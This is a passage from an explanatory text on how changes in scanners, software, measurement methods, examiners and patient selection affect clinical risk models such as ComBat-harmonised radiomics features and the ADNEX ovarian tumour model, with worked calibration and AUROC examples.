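The list of eight stable features may not hold even for other fruit. An earlier group scanned the same kinds of fruit on another machine and recommended 15 stable features for clinical studies, none of which was on the list.

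### A software update in breast elastography

Manufacturers also change step 1 on machines that hospitals already own. Shear wave elastography is an ultrasound technique that measures how fast a wave travels through tissue. Waves travel faster through stiff tissue, and cancers tend to be stiff. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, trained four kinds of model on 1,288 women with a breast mass, 28.6% of whom had cancer. The main predictors were age and wave speed, which was measured with the original software. They then tested the models on 385 women at another centre, where doctors had measured each mass with both the original software and an update that widened the range of speeds.

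The update raised the average reading from about 3.0 to 4.9 metres per second in the same masses. The average in the training data was 4.0, so neither version matched it. The AUROCs on the 385 women were:

| Model | Original software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS | 0.894 | 0.847 |

The researchers set aside the fourth model, a support vector machine, because its probabilities were poorly calibrated. MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines) fits straight line segments that meet at points chosen from the training data.

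Logistic regression and the trees probably improved because the new software measures very stiff masses better, which made the predictor more informative. Cai and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their structure, but did not test this. The models may differ because they handle unusually high readings differently. In logistic regression, each extra unit of speed changes the log-odds by the same amount. Trees do not distinguish between readings above their highest cut-off. A MARS model extends its last straight line beyond the training data, and if that line slopes downwards, the stiffest masses get lower risks. The evidence that MARS got worse is also weaker (p = 0.045) than the evidence that the other two improved (p < 0.001).

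The models could have a high AUROC and still have lost calibration. If a model assigns higher risk to higher speeds, an update that raises readings by more than half will raise nearly everyone's predicted risk. The paper shows calibration plots only for the original software, so readers cannot tell whether a hospital could keep its biopsy threshold after the update.

### Two ways to measure a prostate

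Hospitals sometimes replace the method they use to measure a predictor. Urologists often divide PSA by prostate volume to get PSA density, and many consider a biopsy above 0.15. They can measure the volume with rectal ultrasound or MRI. Capkan and Solakhan (2026), in *Diagnostic and Clinical Impact of Imaging Modality on PSA Density*, compared the two methods in 202 men in Turkey, 64 of whom had significant cancer.

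The median prostate volume was 52.5 mL by ultrasound and 49.0 mL by MRI. Even this small difference can move a man across the 0.15 cut-off for PSA density. At these volumes, a man with a PSA of 7.6 would have a density of 0.145 by ultrasound and 0.155 by MRI. The AUROC was almost the same with ultrasound (0.681) and MRI (0.679), but at the 0.15 cut-off, MRI raised sensitivity from 44% to 66% and lowered specificity from 75% to 60%. These figures imply that 97 men were above the cut-off with MRI and 62 with ultrasound. The paper reports that only 21 men moved above it, which matches the increase among men without significant cancer and seems to leave out the 14 with it.

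A formula with several predictors is less sensitive to the switch. In the Radtke calculator, which includes prostate volume itself as a predictor, a volume measurement 3.5 mL smaller raises the 65-year-old's predicted risk from 35% to about 37%.

The type of scan may not be the cause, either. Capkan and Solakhan traced the prostate slice by slice on MRI, but on ultrasound they used the Swedish radiologists' three-diameter formula, which treats the gland as an ellipsoid. *Reduction of false positives using zone-specific prostate-specific antigen density* compared all three methods in 1,604 men. Volumes averaged 50 mL when traced on MRI and 55 mL with the ellipsoid formula on either MRI or ultrasound. *Integrating PSA Change with PSA Density Enhances Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that another group found no significant difference between ultrasound and MRI volumes in 137 men. A hospital that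 records only "prostate volume" therefore lacks the detail it needs to correct for a change in method.

Nodule diameter is the strongest predictor in the Brock (PanCan) model of lung cancer risk, and *Developing an understanding of artificial intelligence lung nodule risk prediction* notes that manual measurements vary considerably between readers. In *Malignancy risk estimation of screen-detected nodules at baseline CT*, the model's AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.880 across four ways of measuring the diameter. The predicted risks could still differ between methods, because a method that makes every nodule a millimetre larger would raise them and leave the AUROC almost unchanged.

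### ComBat

ComBat is the most common correction for radiomics features. It came from genetics, where laboratories processing samples in batches had the same problem. It assumes that each site shifts and stretches a feature in a fixed way. For one feature, the model of a reading y at site i is

y = α + Xβ + γᵢ + δᵢε

where α is the feature's overall average, X holds facts about the patient such as disease stage, β is the effect of those facts, γᵢ is the site's shift, δᵢ is its stretch, and ε is the remaining variation between patients. ComBat estimates these quantities from pooled data and removes the site's part:

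corrected y = (y − α − Xβ − γᵢ) / δᵢ + α + Xβ

A "site" here can be a hospital, scanner, protocol or reader. ComBat also pulls the estimates for each site towards a common average, which makes them more stable when a site has few patients.

*A guide to ComBat harmonization of imaging biomarkers in multicenter studies* (Orlhac, Eertink and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated data in which a feature averages 8 at site A, with a standard deviation of 3, and 12 at site B, with a standard deviation of 4. The patients are alike, so the difference comes from the scanners. With site A as the reference, α is 8, γ for site B is 4 and δ is 4/3. ComBat converts a reading of 16 at site B to (16 − 8 − 4) / (4/3) + 8 = 11. Both 16 at site B and 11 at site A are one standard deviation above the local average.

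Without a reference site, ComBat moves every site to a shared scale that depends on which sites are in the pool, so adding a hospital changes every site's corrected values. This doesn't matter in a one-off study, but a finished risk model has fixed coefficients, so its inputs must be on the scale used to train it.

ComBat can also convert a threshold from one outlining method to another. Doctors use the total volume of active tumour on a PET scan to identify lymphoma patients with a poor outlook. In 280 patients, the best cut-off was 242 mL when software outlined each tumour at 41% of its peak signal. A neural network drew smaller outlines, and ComBat converted the cut-off to 0.61 × 242 − 28.64 = 119 mL. Applied to the network's volumes, the new cut-off raised sensitivity from 41% to 64% and lowered specificity from 77% to 58%. The combined gain in sensitivity and specificity was small, but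 the converted cut-off was close to the best one for the network, 112 mL.

### Where ComBat fails

The most serious problem arises when sites differ in disease as well as in equipment. Suppose site A has equal numbers of patients with limited disease, who average 8, and advanced disease, who average 10. Site B uses the other scanner and has only patients with limited disease, who average 12. If the ComBat model omits stage, it shifts site B's average to site A's overall average of 9. Site B's patients then average one point higher than site A's patients with the same disease, an error half as large as the real difference between the stages. Including stage in X fixes this, unless one site has only advanced disease and the other only limited disease. The error then cannot be fixed, because the effects of scanner and stage cannot be separated in the data.

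ComBat can preserve the effect of a disease only if each patient's disease status is entered, and a patient waiting for a diagnosis has no value to enter. *Multi-scale radiomics in pelvic MRI for endometriosis subtyping* (2026), for example, protects the effect of the label for endometrioma, a type of ovarian cyst. The version of the ComBat formula with X in the guide by Orlhac and colleagues lacks the final Xβ, so a programmer who copied it would remove the disease effect that X is meant to protect.

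In *Evaluation of radiomic feature harmonization techniques for benign and malignant pulmonary nodules*, Huchthausen, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied 567 chest CT scans from one hospital. Doctors there gave contrast dye more often when they already suspected cancer, so its use was linked to the diagnosis. The researchers tested whether each feature still differed between scanner settings within the benign or the malignant group after correction. With ordinary ComBat, 2.1% of features no longer differed. That rose to 27.3% when the group was added as a covariate, and to 90.9% when each group was corrected separately.

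The 90.9% is partly a result of the design, because separate correction equalises the groups that the test compares. Separate correction also requires knowing the diagnosis of some test patients. The fairest results come from the screening scans, which a hospital can identify without a diagnosis. On these scans, average accuracy across sick and healthy patients was 75.6% with the covariate and 70.8% with separate correction, which was not a significant improvement over uncorrected features.

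ComBat is also less reliable when sites are small. Orlhac and colleagues recommend at least 20 to 30 patients per site, plus the same number for each category of a covariate. In the example above, the average of five patients from site B would be uncertain by about ±3.5 points, nearly as much as the 4-point shift it is meant to measure. With 25 patients, the uncertainty would be about ±1.6 points. *Nonlinear Lifespan Trajectories of Memory and Fluid Reasoning* did not use ComBat, partly because its three makes of scanner had supplied 595, 108 and 11 scans.

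In the extreme case, a new scanner has only one patient, so the site's average is that patient's own reading. Without the pull towards a common average, ComBat would convert the reading to the reference average, however abnormal it was. The stretch would be impossible to estimate. A hospital can apply an existing correction to later patients on the same scanner if they resemble the earlier ones, but it has no such correction for the first patient. *Distributed Harmonization* proposes that similar sites share one correction and that a new site use the correction of the group it matches.

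A correction also applies only to the feature and tissue it was estimated from. When Orlhac and colleagues compared two PET centres, the formula for converting a peak signal of y between them was 1.05y + 0.07 in healthy liver and 1.13y + 1.84 in breast tumours. A tumour reading of 10 becomes 13.1 with the tumour formula but 10.6 with the liver formula. Blurring affects a small tumour much more than a large, uniform organ, so a correction estimated from a phantom or healthy tissue can't be used for a tumour.

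### Correcting features or discarding them

Removing scanner effects does not necessarily improve predictions. *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization* (Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that selects which scanner settings to correct for, if any. In 422 lung cancer patients, it selected the reconstruction kernel, which controls how sharp a CT image looks. Correcting for the kernel lowered a measure of scanner effects from 0.276 to 0.032, while correcting for the manufacturer, a more obvious choice, lowered it only to 0.176.

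Yet none of 24 comparisons showed a significant difference in AUROC between this program and the alternatives, including no correction. Breast MRI models trained on 980 women also did about equally well at outside centres with and without correction (0.652 and 0.649 in the largest group). The researchers suggest that their models used too few features to benefit, that the scanner effects were unrelated to the outcomes, and that a correction fitted on the training centres cannot remove effects specific to new ones. They did not measure calibration, which a shift in a feature would harm most, so the result does not show that correction is useless.

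Other studies report gains from ComBat, including *Impact of ComBat harmonization on MRI radiomic-analysis of nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, which pooled patients from two centres. Orlhac and colleagues counted 51 radiomics papers that used ComBat. Performance improved in 41% and did not improve in 18%. The other 41% reported only results after ComBat correction, so the overall success rate is unknown.

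Keeping only reproducible features avoids several of ComBat's problems, because it needs no diagnoses and works on the first patient from a new scanner. However, a model restricted to Bernatz's eight features would have little information about a tumour beyond its size and shape. That loss may be small, since Bernatz and colleagues cite a reanalysis of a well-known CT radiomics signature, which found that its features might have been standing in for tumour volume. Khan and colleagues did not try ComBat on the fruit, and Lozano-Montoya and colleagues compared only versions of ComBat, so neither study shows which approach works better.

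Neither approach deals well with inconsistent outlines. Partial outlines of the fruit changed the stable features. ComBat can treat each reader or outlining method as a site, but this works only if each one differs from the others in a consistent way. Orlhac and colleagues tested two outlining methods on 140 lymphoma patients, and the methods gave identical tumour volumes in 60 patients and different ones in the other 80. ComBat fitted one correction to all 140, so it also altered the 60 volumes that had matched.

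## Ovarian tumour risk scored by novice and expert examiners

Ultrasound examiners influence a risk model's inputs more than people who outline lesions do, because the same person moves the probe, interprets the image and enters the findings. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model used earlier to explain calibration, depends on examiners in this way. The International Ovarian Tumor Analysis (IOTA) group developed it on 5,909 women at 24 centres in 10 countries. All of them had surgery for a mass on or beside an ovary, and experienced examiners described the masses. Hospital examiners of every level now use the model, and some manufacturers build it into their ultrasound machines.

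### Nine predictors and five probabilities

ADNEX has three clinical predictors, which Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2024), in *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, list as age, the blood level of CA125 (a protein that ovarian cancers often raise) and whether the hospital is an oncology centre. The other six come from the ultrasound examination:

- the largest diameter of the mass
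- the share of it that is solid, calculated as the largest diameter of the largest solid part divided by the largest diameter of the mass
- the number of papillary projections, which are small growths from the wall of a cyst into its cavity
- whether the cyst has more than 10 compartments, called locules
- whether the mass casts acoustic shadows, the dark bands behind tissue that blocks sound
- whether there is free fluid in the abdomen

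The formula receives no image, only these descriptions. A second version leaves out CA125.

ADNEX is a multinomial logistic regression, which extends ordinary logistic regression to more than two outcomes. For each of four malignant types (borderline, stage I, stage II to IV, and a metastasis from another organ), it adds up the weighted predictors to get a score z, the log of that type's probability relative to a benign mass. The probability of type k is then

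p_k = e^(z_k) / (1 + e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3) + e^(z_4))

and the total risk of malignancy is the sum of the four probabilities. Suppose a woman's scores are −3, −4, −4.5 and −5. The four exponentials add up to 0.086, so her risk is 0.086/1.086, or 7.9%. If another examiner sees an extra papillary projection and this raises every score by 0.4, her risk becomes 11.4%. An international consensus statement recommends referral to an oncology centre from 10%, so the two examiners would send her to different places.

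Barreñada and colleagues pooled 47 external validations with 17,007 tumours. Among women who had surgery, the AUROC was 0.93 for both versions of the model, and they expect the AUROC at a new centre to fall between 0.85 and 0.98. Few of the studies examined calibration. Thirty-five of the 47 took place only in oncology centres, and most validations have tested the model with experienced examiners, so the pooled AUROC is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a general clinic.

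### What noisier readings do

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, worked out what happens when the people who use a model measure a predictor differently from the people who built it. They borrow a standard description of measurement error. Let X be a careful measurement of a predictor, and let an examiner's reading be

W = X + U

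where U is a random error that averages zero and has nothing to do with X or with the disease. The reliability of the readings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between patients:

L = var(X) / var(W)

Suppose the outcome Y rises by β for each unit of X. The best-fitting line through the noisier readings W has slope cov(Y,W)/var(W). The error is unrelated to the outcome, so cov(Y,W) is still β × var(X), and the slope is βL, where L = var(X)/var(W). Noise therefore flattens the line. A model built on expert readings with L = 0.9 has a coefficient of 0.9β, but the best-fitting coefficient for novices with L = 0.6 is only 0.6β. When novices use the model, its calibration slope is 0.6β/0.9β, or about 0.67, so its predictions are too extreme for them.

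This result is exact for a linear model. It also holds for log-odds if the readings follow normal distributions with the same spread in benign and malignant masses and L is calculated within each group. It roughly matches the simulations by Luijken and colleagues: in the runs where readings were noisier in use than in development, the average slope was 0.43 by the formula and 0.38 in the simulations.

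Systematic over-grading is a different problem. An examiner who reads every mass 0.3 units too high has the same kind of effect as the scanner that added 0.4 to every score. In simulations by Luijken and colleagues, a constant shift likewise changed the calibration intercept but not the AUROC.

To compare the two faults, suppose careful measurements average 0 in benign masses and 2 in malignant ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and 30% of the masses are malignant. The model was built from measurements by experts with L = 0.9, and the hospital refers women whose predicted risk is at least 10%.

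| | Experts | Noisier readers (L = 0.6) | Experts who read 0.3 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Real risk when the model predicts 10% | 10% | 15% | 6% |
| Malignant masses below the threshold | 4.8% | 8.8% | 2.6% |
| Benign masses above the threshold | 41% | 42% | 52% |

At this threshold, noise nearly doubles the number of missed cancers but hardly changes the number of false alarms. Examiners who over-grade detect a few more cancers but send many more women with benign masses to the oncology centre. A hospital can correct over-grading by subtracting a constant. It can also correct the slope for noisy readers, but no change to the formula will restore their AUROC.

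The effect on ADNEX should be smaller than in the table, because examiners cannot misread a woman's age and the laboratory supplies CA125. In the simulations, models that kept one well-measured predictor lost less performance. The equation W = X + U also fits some of ADNEX's predictors badly. For a yes-or-no predictor such as shadows, the error depends on the true answer, since a reader can only miss shadows that are present or report ones that are absent. Examiners who already suspect cancer may also look harder for solid tissue, which makes the error depend on the disease and can raise or lower the AUROC.

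Luijken (2022), in *The impact of epidemiologic methods on findings in studies of causal effects*, tested the effect of changing the definition of one predictor at a time in models related to ADNEX, which had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.94. Luijken fitted each model to data on 5,914 women from earlier IOTA studies using one definition of a predictor, then applied it to the same women using another.

| Change in how one predictor is recorded | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Change in AUROC |
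|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter of the solid part no longer capped at 50 mm | −0.44 | 0.71 | −0.009 |
| Blood flow scored only 1 or 4 instead of 1 to 4 | −0.12 | 0.85 | −0.008 |
| "Many locules" counted from 5 instead of 10 | −0.21 | 1.00 | +0.002 |
| Mean instead of largest diameter of the solid part | +0.13 | 1.03 | 0.000 |

An evaluation that reported only the AUROC would have missed all four changes. Each comparison used the same women, so case mix cannot explain the lost calibration. But Luijken simulated the changes in definitions on a computer, and real novices may make several of these mistakes at once.

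### Experience and case mix in 21 Italian centres

The 2023 validation *Benign descriptors and ADNEX in two‐step strategy to estimate risk of malignancy* called for a large study that records each examiner's experience before recruiting patients. IOTA phase 6, reported by Moro, Momi and colleagues (2025) in *External validation of ultrasound-based models*, had already done this. It enrolled 1,431 women at 10 oncology centres and 11 other centres in Italy between May 2017 and March 2020. Every woman had surgery within 180 days of the scan, so the study excludes masses that doctors chose to watch. Pathologists found a malignant tumour in 30.5% of the women.

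The AUROC was 0.92 for ADNEX with CA125 and 0.91 without it. At the 10% threshold, the version with CA125 identified 92% of malignant tumours and correctly classified 80% of benign ones. Both versions underestimated risk, with observed-to-expected ratios of 1.18 with CA125 and 1.11 without it. The AUROC of every IOTA model stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 in every subgroup, including the least experienced examiners, and the researchers conclude that hospitals can use the models widely.

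The examiner subgroups saw different kinds of patients, though. Moro and colleagues measured examiners' experience by the number of gynaecological scans each had done before the study and, separately, by the three levels of the European ultrasound federation (EFSUMB).

| Examiner | Women | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 scans | 123 | 17% |
| 500 to 5,000 scans | 650 | 27% |
| More than 5,000 scans | 658 | 37% |
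| EFSUMB level 1 (lowest) | 118 | 19% |
| EFSUMB level 2 | 884 | 32% |
| EFSUMB level 3 | 429 | 31% |

The odds of malignancy were 2.8 times as high among patients of the most experienced examiners as among patients of the least experienced. Referral probably explains part of this, since 36% of the masses at oncology centres were malignant, compared with 20% elsewhere. If novices also get the easier masses, their mistakes may not show in the AUROC. In the example above, noisier reading lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.86. It would return to 0.91 if the novices' benign and malignant masses differed by 2.45 units instead of 2.

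The group with the fewest scans had only 21 malignant and 102 benign masses, so an AUROC of 0.92 is uncertain by about 0.08 either way. The study therefore could not have detected a loss as large as the one in the example.

Comparing examiners at EFSUMB levels 2 and 3 avoids part of the problem, because almost the same share of their patients had a malignant tumour. Level 3 examiners had a slightly higher AUROC and slightly better calibration. Moro and colleagues hesitate to credit this to skill, since tumour types may still have differed.

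All the examiners had also taken an IOTA course and passed its test. The study therefore supports the use of ADNEX by inexperienced examiners who have learned its definitions, but provides no evidence about those who have not.

### The same masses, described twice

Researchers can remove the case mix problem by having two people describe the same women's masses. A Danish study, *Clinical use of the IOTA terminology in routine clinical practice* (2026), came close to this at 14 gynaecology departments and general gynaecology practices. Clinicians with varying experience and certification recorded their findings in IOTA terms during routine work. Three certified experts, blinded during the review, then checked the descriptions against stored images and corrected obvious departures from the definitions. Unlike the Italian study, it also included women who did not have surgery, and used their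 follow-up as the outcome.

In 198 of the 948 women with complete data (20.9%), the description did not follow the IOTA definitions. Correcting these descriptions raised ADNEX's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.934. Among women with an ADNEX risk below 10%, 4.3% had a malignant tumour when the model used the original descriptions and 3.2% when it used the corrected ones. Among those above 10%, the share with a malignant tumour rose from 48.6% to 52.0%.

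Because the women were the same before and after, these gains come only from correcting the descriptions. They may still understate the harm of poor descriptions. The experts corrected only obvious errors, and they worked from still images that the original clinician had chosen to save, so they could not add a papillary projection that the clinician had never imaged.

Overall calibration did not change, which is surprising if the errors were random. Under the simple model above, noise that lowers an AUROC from 0.934 to 0.908 also multiplies the calibration slope by about 0.78, so correcting the errors should have made the slope visibly steeper. Perhaps many clinicians shared the same misunderstandings, so the errors were not independent. The researchers judged calibration from plots, where a moderate change in slope can also be hard to see when most women have low risks. The prediction error,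 which reflects both ranking and calibration, did fall.

### One novice at the Mayo Clinic

De Vitis, Schivardi and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Algorithms for Adnexal Masses in the Hands of a Novice Operator*, had a single examiner at EFSUMB level 1 assess the masses of 556 women treated at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota in 2019. The masses were malignant in 104 cases. The novice's AUROC was 0.90 with ADNEX and 0.91 with the two-step strategy, in which the examiner first looks for a few features of obviously benign masses and uses ADNEX only if none applies.

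The two-step strategy and O-RADS, a related classification, both have a category for masses that are almost certainly benign, of which fewer than 1% should be malignant. About 2% of the masses that the novice placed in this category were malignant, whichever algorithm the novice used. The novice wrongly placed seven tumours there, four borderline tumours and three metastases. With only seven, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.9% to more than 4%, so the excess may be partly due to chance. The Italian examiners did better with the two-step strategy, with four malignant tumours among 411 masses in this category.

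The excess matters because doctors may leave such masses in place. Noise would also produce this pattern, since overly extreme predictions are too low at the bottom of the scale. But the study was retrospective, so it tested how the novice classified masses, not how well a novice scans. Another novice might have done much better or worse.

### Eleven examiners and 70 videos

In *Ultrasonographic diagnosis of adnexal masses*, Massobrio, Mariani and colleagues (2023) measured how much examiners differ. They showed short videos of the same 70 masses to four gynaecologists with at least 10 years of ultrasound experience, three with 3 to 10 years, and four residents. They report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when examiners agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

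Kappa for whether a mass had papillary projections was 0.69 among the most experienced readers, 0.51 in the middle group and 0.48 among the residents. For a yes-or-no reading, kappa is close to the reliability L if the readers make independent errors at similar rates. A model built from the experienced readers' answers and used with the residents' answers would then have a calibration slope of about 0.48/0.69, or 0.70, if papillary projections were its only predictor. Even the experienced group's kappa was well below the 0.9 in the example.

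These figures probably overstate how well all the observers would perform in practice. Experts had recorded the videos, and the observers received the mass's size and a description of its solid parts, so they did not have to find or measure the mass.

Observers can disagree about a single feature and still agree on the model's advice. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of IOTA Simple Rules, the ADNEX Model*, a 2026 study of a surgical cohort, observers agreed well on whether a woman's ADNEX risk was above or below the 10% threshold (kappa 0.79). Most masses score far enough from the threshold that misreading a papillary projection does not move them across it.

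The residents also differed from one another. When asked simply to judge whether each mass was benign or malignant, the two without IOTA certification correctly identified only 42% and 44% of benign masses, while the two with it identified 78% and 87%. All four identified at least 88% of malignant masses. The uncertified residents' errors were systematic, in that they tended to call benign masses malignant. Four residents are too few to show that the course made the difference, and those who sought certification may already have been keener on ultrasound.

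### Over-grading on prostate MRI

Examiners using ADNEX enter tumour features, and a formula calculates the risk. The prostate calculators instead include PI-RADS, a 1-to-5 grade that already reflects the radiologist's overall judgement. In *Predicting prostate cancer in men with PSA levels of 4–10 ng/mL* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a radiologist with 5 years of experience and one with more than 20 graded the scans of the same 171 Chinese men, 66 of whom had cancer. They gave the same grade to 131 men. Of the other 40, the junior radiologist graded 27 higher than the senior and 13 lower, a statistically significant imbalance (p = 0.03).

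The AUROC was 0.801 for the junior's grades and 0.886 for the senior's. The same grade also meant different things:

| PI-RADS grade | Junior: men with cancer | Senior: men with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 of 96 (14%) | 12 of 111 (11%) |
| 4 | 41 of 59 (69%) | 42 of 48 (88%) |
| 5 | 12 of 16 (75%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |

A calculator with one fixed weight for grade 4 cannot suit both radiologists, but over-grading explains little of the difference. In Radtke's formula, the junior's grades would raise the average log-odds by only 0.09 compared with the senior's, which would move the 65-year-old man's risk from 35% to 37%. Most of the loss in AUROC came from men whom the junior graded up or down regardless of whether they had cancer, and correcting for over-grading would not fix this.

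The least experienced readers don't always over-grade the most. In *Characterization of high-grade prostate cancer at multiparametric MRI*, Di Franco, Souchon and colleagues (2023) asked 21 radiologists to grade the same 240 lesions, a third of which were significant cancers. Seven were seniors with at least 5 years of experience, seven were seniors with less, and seven were juniors, who took a two-hour class first. Their AUROCs were 0.80, 0.74 and 0.74 respectively. At a threshold of grade 4, the experienced seniors correctly cleared 51% of the lesions that weren't significant cancers, the juniors 42% and the less experienced seniors 26%. The gaps between the juniors and either group of seniors at this threshold could be chance, but a hospital can't tell from its readers' years of experience whether they will over-grade or under-grade.

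Massobrio and colleagues had observers classify ovarian masses on video, both by their own verdict and by IOTA's Simple Rules, which use ten listed features. For the observers' own verdicts, kappa was 0.70 in the most experienced group and 0.33 among the residents. With the rules, it was 0.50 and 0.40. The gap between the groups was narrower with the rules, partly because the experts agreed less. A model that takes features as inputs should therefore depend less on the examiner's experience than one that takes an overall grade, but it may also lose some of what experts see.

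### Shared definitions and certification

The simplest remedy is to teach all examiners the definitions that the model's developers used. The Danish study suggests that strict adherence to them could raise the AUROC by about 0.026 and leave roughly one fewer malignant tumour undetected for every 90 women whose ADNEX risk is below the threshold. The gain is modest, but it requires no new equipment or change to the model.

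The evidence for the effect of certification is indirect, because the Italian study had no uncertified examiners and the video study had only two certified and two uncertified residents. The effect of training may also fade, so a hospital would have to check examiners' descriptions from time to time.

### Building the model on mixed readings

Luijken recommends that developers of a model measure predictors the way its eventual users will. If novices will use the model, novices should supply some of the readings used to build it.

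Suppose experts, with a reliability of 0.9, and novices, with a reliability of 0.6, each provide half of the development readings and see the same kind of patient. The average variance of the readings is then 1.39 times that of X, so the pooled reliability is 0.72. The novices' calibration slope rises from 0.67 with the experts' model to 0.6/0.72, or 0.83, so their predictions improve. The experts' slope becomes 0.9/0.72, or 1.25, which means their predictions are not extreme enough.

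In principle, developers could solve this by adding the examiner's experience to the model as a predictor and letting the other coefficients depend on it. But with data like those from Italy, the model would have the same problem as the X-ray networks that recognised the hospital. It would learn that a mass described by a novice is less likely to be malignant, because novices saw fewer cancers. If a clinic later assigned its novices to the women with the most worrying masses, the model would underestimate those women's risk. Developers could avoid this by having both kinds of examiner describe the same masses.

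Mixing cannot restore information lost in noisy readings. A developer could instead build the model on expert readings and put the effort into training its users.

### Expert re-reading before use

A hospital can also measure its own examiners' errors before it relies on the model, by having an expert describe a sample of masses that local examiners have already described, without seeing their answers. The average difference between the two sets of readings estimates the systematic error, but estimating the random error takes another step.

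If the expert's errors and the novice's are independent, the covariance of their readings equals var(X). Dividing it by the variance of each person's readings gives each person's reliability, even though nobody knows the true values. If the local expert reads about as well as the model's developers did, the expected calibration slope is the novice's reliability divided by the expert's, which simplifies to

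slope = variance of the expert's readings / variance of the novice's readings

In the earlier example, this is 1.11/1.67, or 0.67. The check needs no diagnoses, so a hospital can do it in weeks.

With a sample of 100 masses, a hospital whose examiners broke the definitions as often as the Danish ones would measure that rate to within about 8 percentage points either way, and with 250 to within 5. Checking rare features such as papillary projections would take more masses. If the expert works from stored images, both readers lack whatever the images leave out, so their errors are not independent and the novice looks more reliable than a second scan would show.

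In *Quantitative prediction error analysis*, a 2022 study of models that predict future events, Luijken, Song and Groenwold propose a more general version of this check. The hospital specifies how it expects its measurements to differ from those in the validation study, then calculates how much the model's performance would change. The result depends on how accurate that guess is, so re-reading a sample is worth the effort.

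### Letting software read the images

Another option is to remove the examiner's description altogether. Wu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence-based model*, trained a neural network on ultrasound images, age and CA125 from Chinese hospitals to classify masses as benign, borderline or malignant. In 340 women from a hospital that had supplied no training data, it separated benign masses from the rest with an AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.953 for ADNEX. Adding age and CA125 did not improve on the images alone.

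The network matched ADNEX without anyone having to count projections or locules. It helped most as an aid to 11 radiologists, whose average accuracy over the three classes rose from 72.3% to 88.0%. Junior radiologists gained 20 percentage points and the expert gained 2. Agreement (kappa) between pairs of radiologists rose from 0.17–0.78 to 0.86–0.98.

The radiologists agreed with each other partly because they agreed with the software. They were still wrong about 12% of the time, and with kappas this high they must mostly have been wrong about the same women. The network corrected many of their errors but also introduced new ones. When readers err independently, a hospital can spot difficult cases because the readers disagree, and a shared aid removes much of this warning.

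A network that reads the images directly also depends less on the examiner than ADNEX does, but more on the ultrasound machine, as the mammography networks did. GE machines had examined 66% of the women in the study, while machines from four of the nine makers had examined only 22 women in total. Wu and colleagues found similar accuracy across types of equipment, but they had too few women for some makers to detect a moderate loss.

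An examiner must still find the mass and record it. On videos of 159 women from another hospital, the network's accuracy was 79.9% even with an expert's manual corrections, compared with 85.6% on the still images. The two groups of women also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of video alone. All the recordings came from hospital archives, and the study did not test the network on images taken by novices.

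## Risk models tested on a different selection of patients

Most tests of ovarian tumour models, including the Italian study of examiners, cover only women who had surgery, because a pathologist makes the diagnosis from the removed tissue. Of the 47 validations of ADNEX that Barreñada and colleagues reviewed, 43 were limited to these women. But doctors operate on the masses that worry them or cause symptoms and leave many others in place. A surgical study therefore gives little evidence about women whose doctors are still deciding whether to operate.

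Eight of the 47 studies narrowed the group further by selecting women by their final diagnosis, for example by leaving out those with borderline tumours. Many studies also dropped women with incomplete records, which removes benign-looking masses because doctors order the CA125 blood test less often when they expect a mass to be harmless.

### Women who kept their masses

IOTA5, a study by the group that developed ADNEX, recruited women with a mass whether or not they went on to have surgery. *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* (Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues, 2020) analysed 4,905 women from 17 centres. Surgery without a follow-up scan was performed on 2,638 women, 1,958 had at least one follow-up scan, and the researchers had no information on the other 309 after the first visit. CA125 was missing for 32% of women whose examiner suggested surgery and 77% of those whose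 examiner suggested follow-up.

For women who did not have surgery, the outcome was based on about a year of follow-up. A mass counted as benign if it disappeared (465 women) or if the examiner judged it probably or certainly benign at every visit (911 women). The researchers treated 486 outcomes as uncertain and filled them in statistically.

For ADNEX with CA125, the AUROC was 0.94 in all women, 0.92 in those who had surgery and 0.89 in those with a follow-up scan. The last AUROC is uncertain (0.81 to 0.94) because only about 2% of the women with a follow-up scan had a malignant tumour. In all women, the calibration intercept was 0.19 and the slope 1.11, so a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of roughly 12%. ADNEX therefore slightly underestimated risk overall. It overestimated risk in women with a follow-up scan, so it must have underestimated risk in those who had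 surgery, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

For the 911 women, the examiner who decided that a mass still looked benign had also described it for ADNEX, so the outcome was not independent of the model. A borderline tumour that resembled a harmless cyst could count as a correct prediction. Van Calster's group checked this by treating all 1,419 outcomes that relied on the examiner's judgement as unknown and estimating them statistically. The results were similar, but the statistical method used the model's own predictors, so the check was not fully independent either.

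### Masses removed from the data after surgery

*Comparative Diagnostic Performance of IOTA Simple Rules, the ADNEX Model*, a 2026 study from Nanjing, China, covers 429 women who had surgery at one hospital. The data the researchers received already excluded every woman whose mass turned out to be a mature teratoma, an endometriotic cyst or a broad-ligament leiomyoma, all of which are benign.

The AUROC was 0.92, the same as for the women in IOTA5 who had surgery. The calibration slope was 1.022, close to the ideal value of 1, but the intercept was 0.865. The odds of malignancy were therefore about 2.4 times as high as ADNEX predicted, and a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 21%.

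The missing masses probably explain part of this. In IOTA5, teratomas and endometriotic cysts made up 35% of the masses that examiners thought were benign. Removing 35% of the benign masses at random would multiply the odds of malignancy by 1/0.65, which adds 0.43 to the intercept, or half of what the study found. The effect would be smaller if ADNEX had already given these masses low risks. Other causes, such as the hospital's choice of patients for surgery, must account for the rest.

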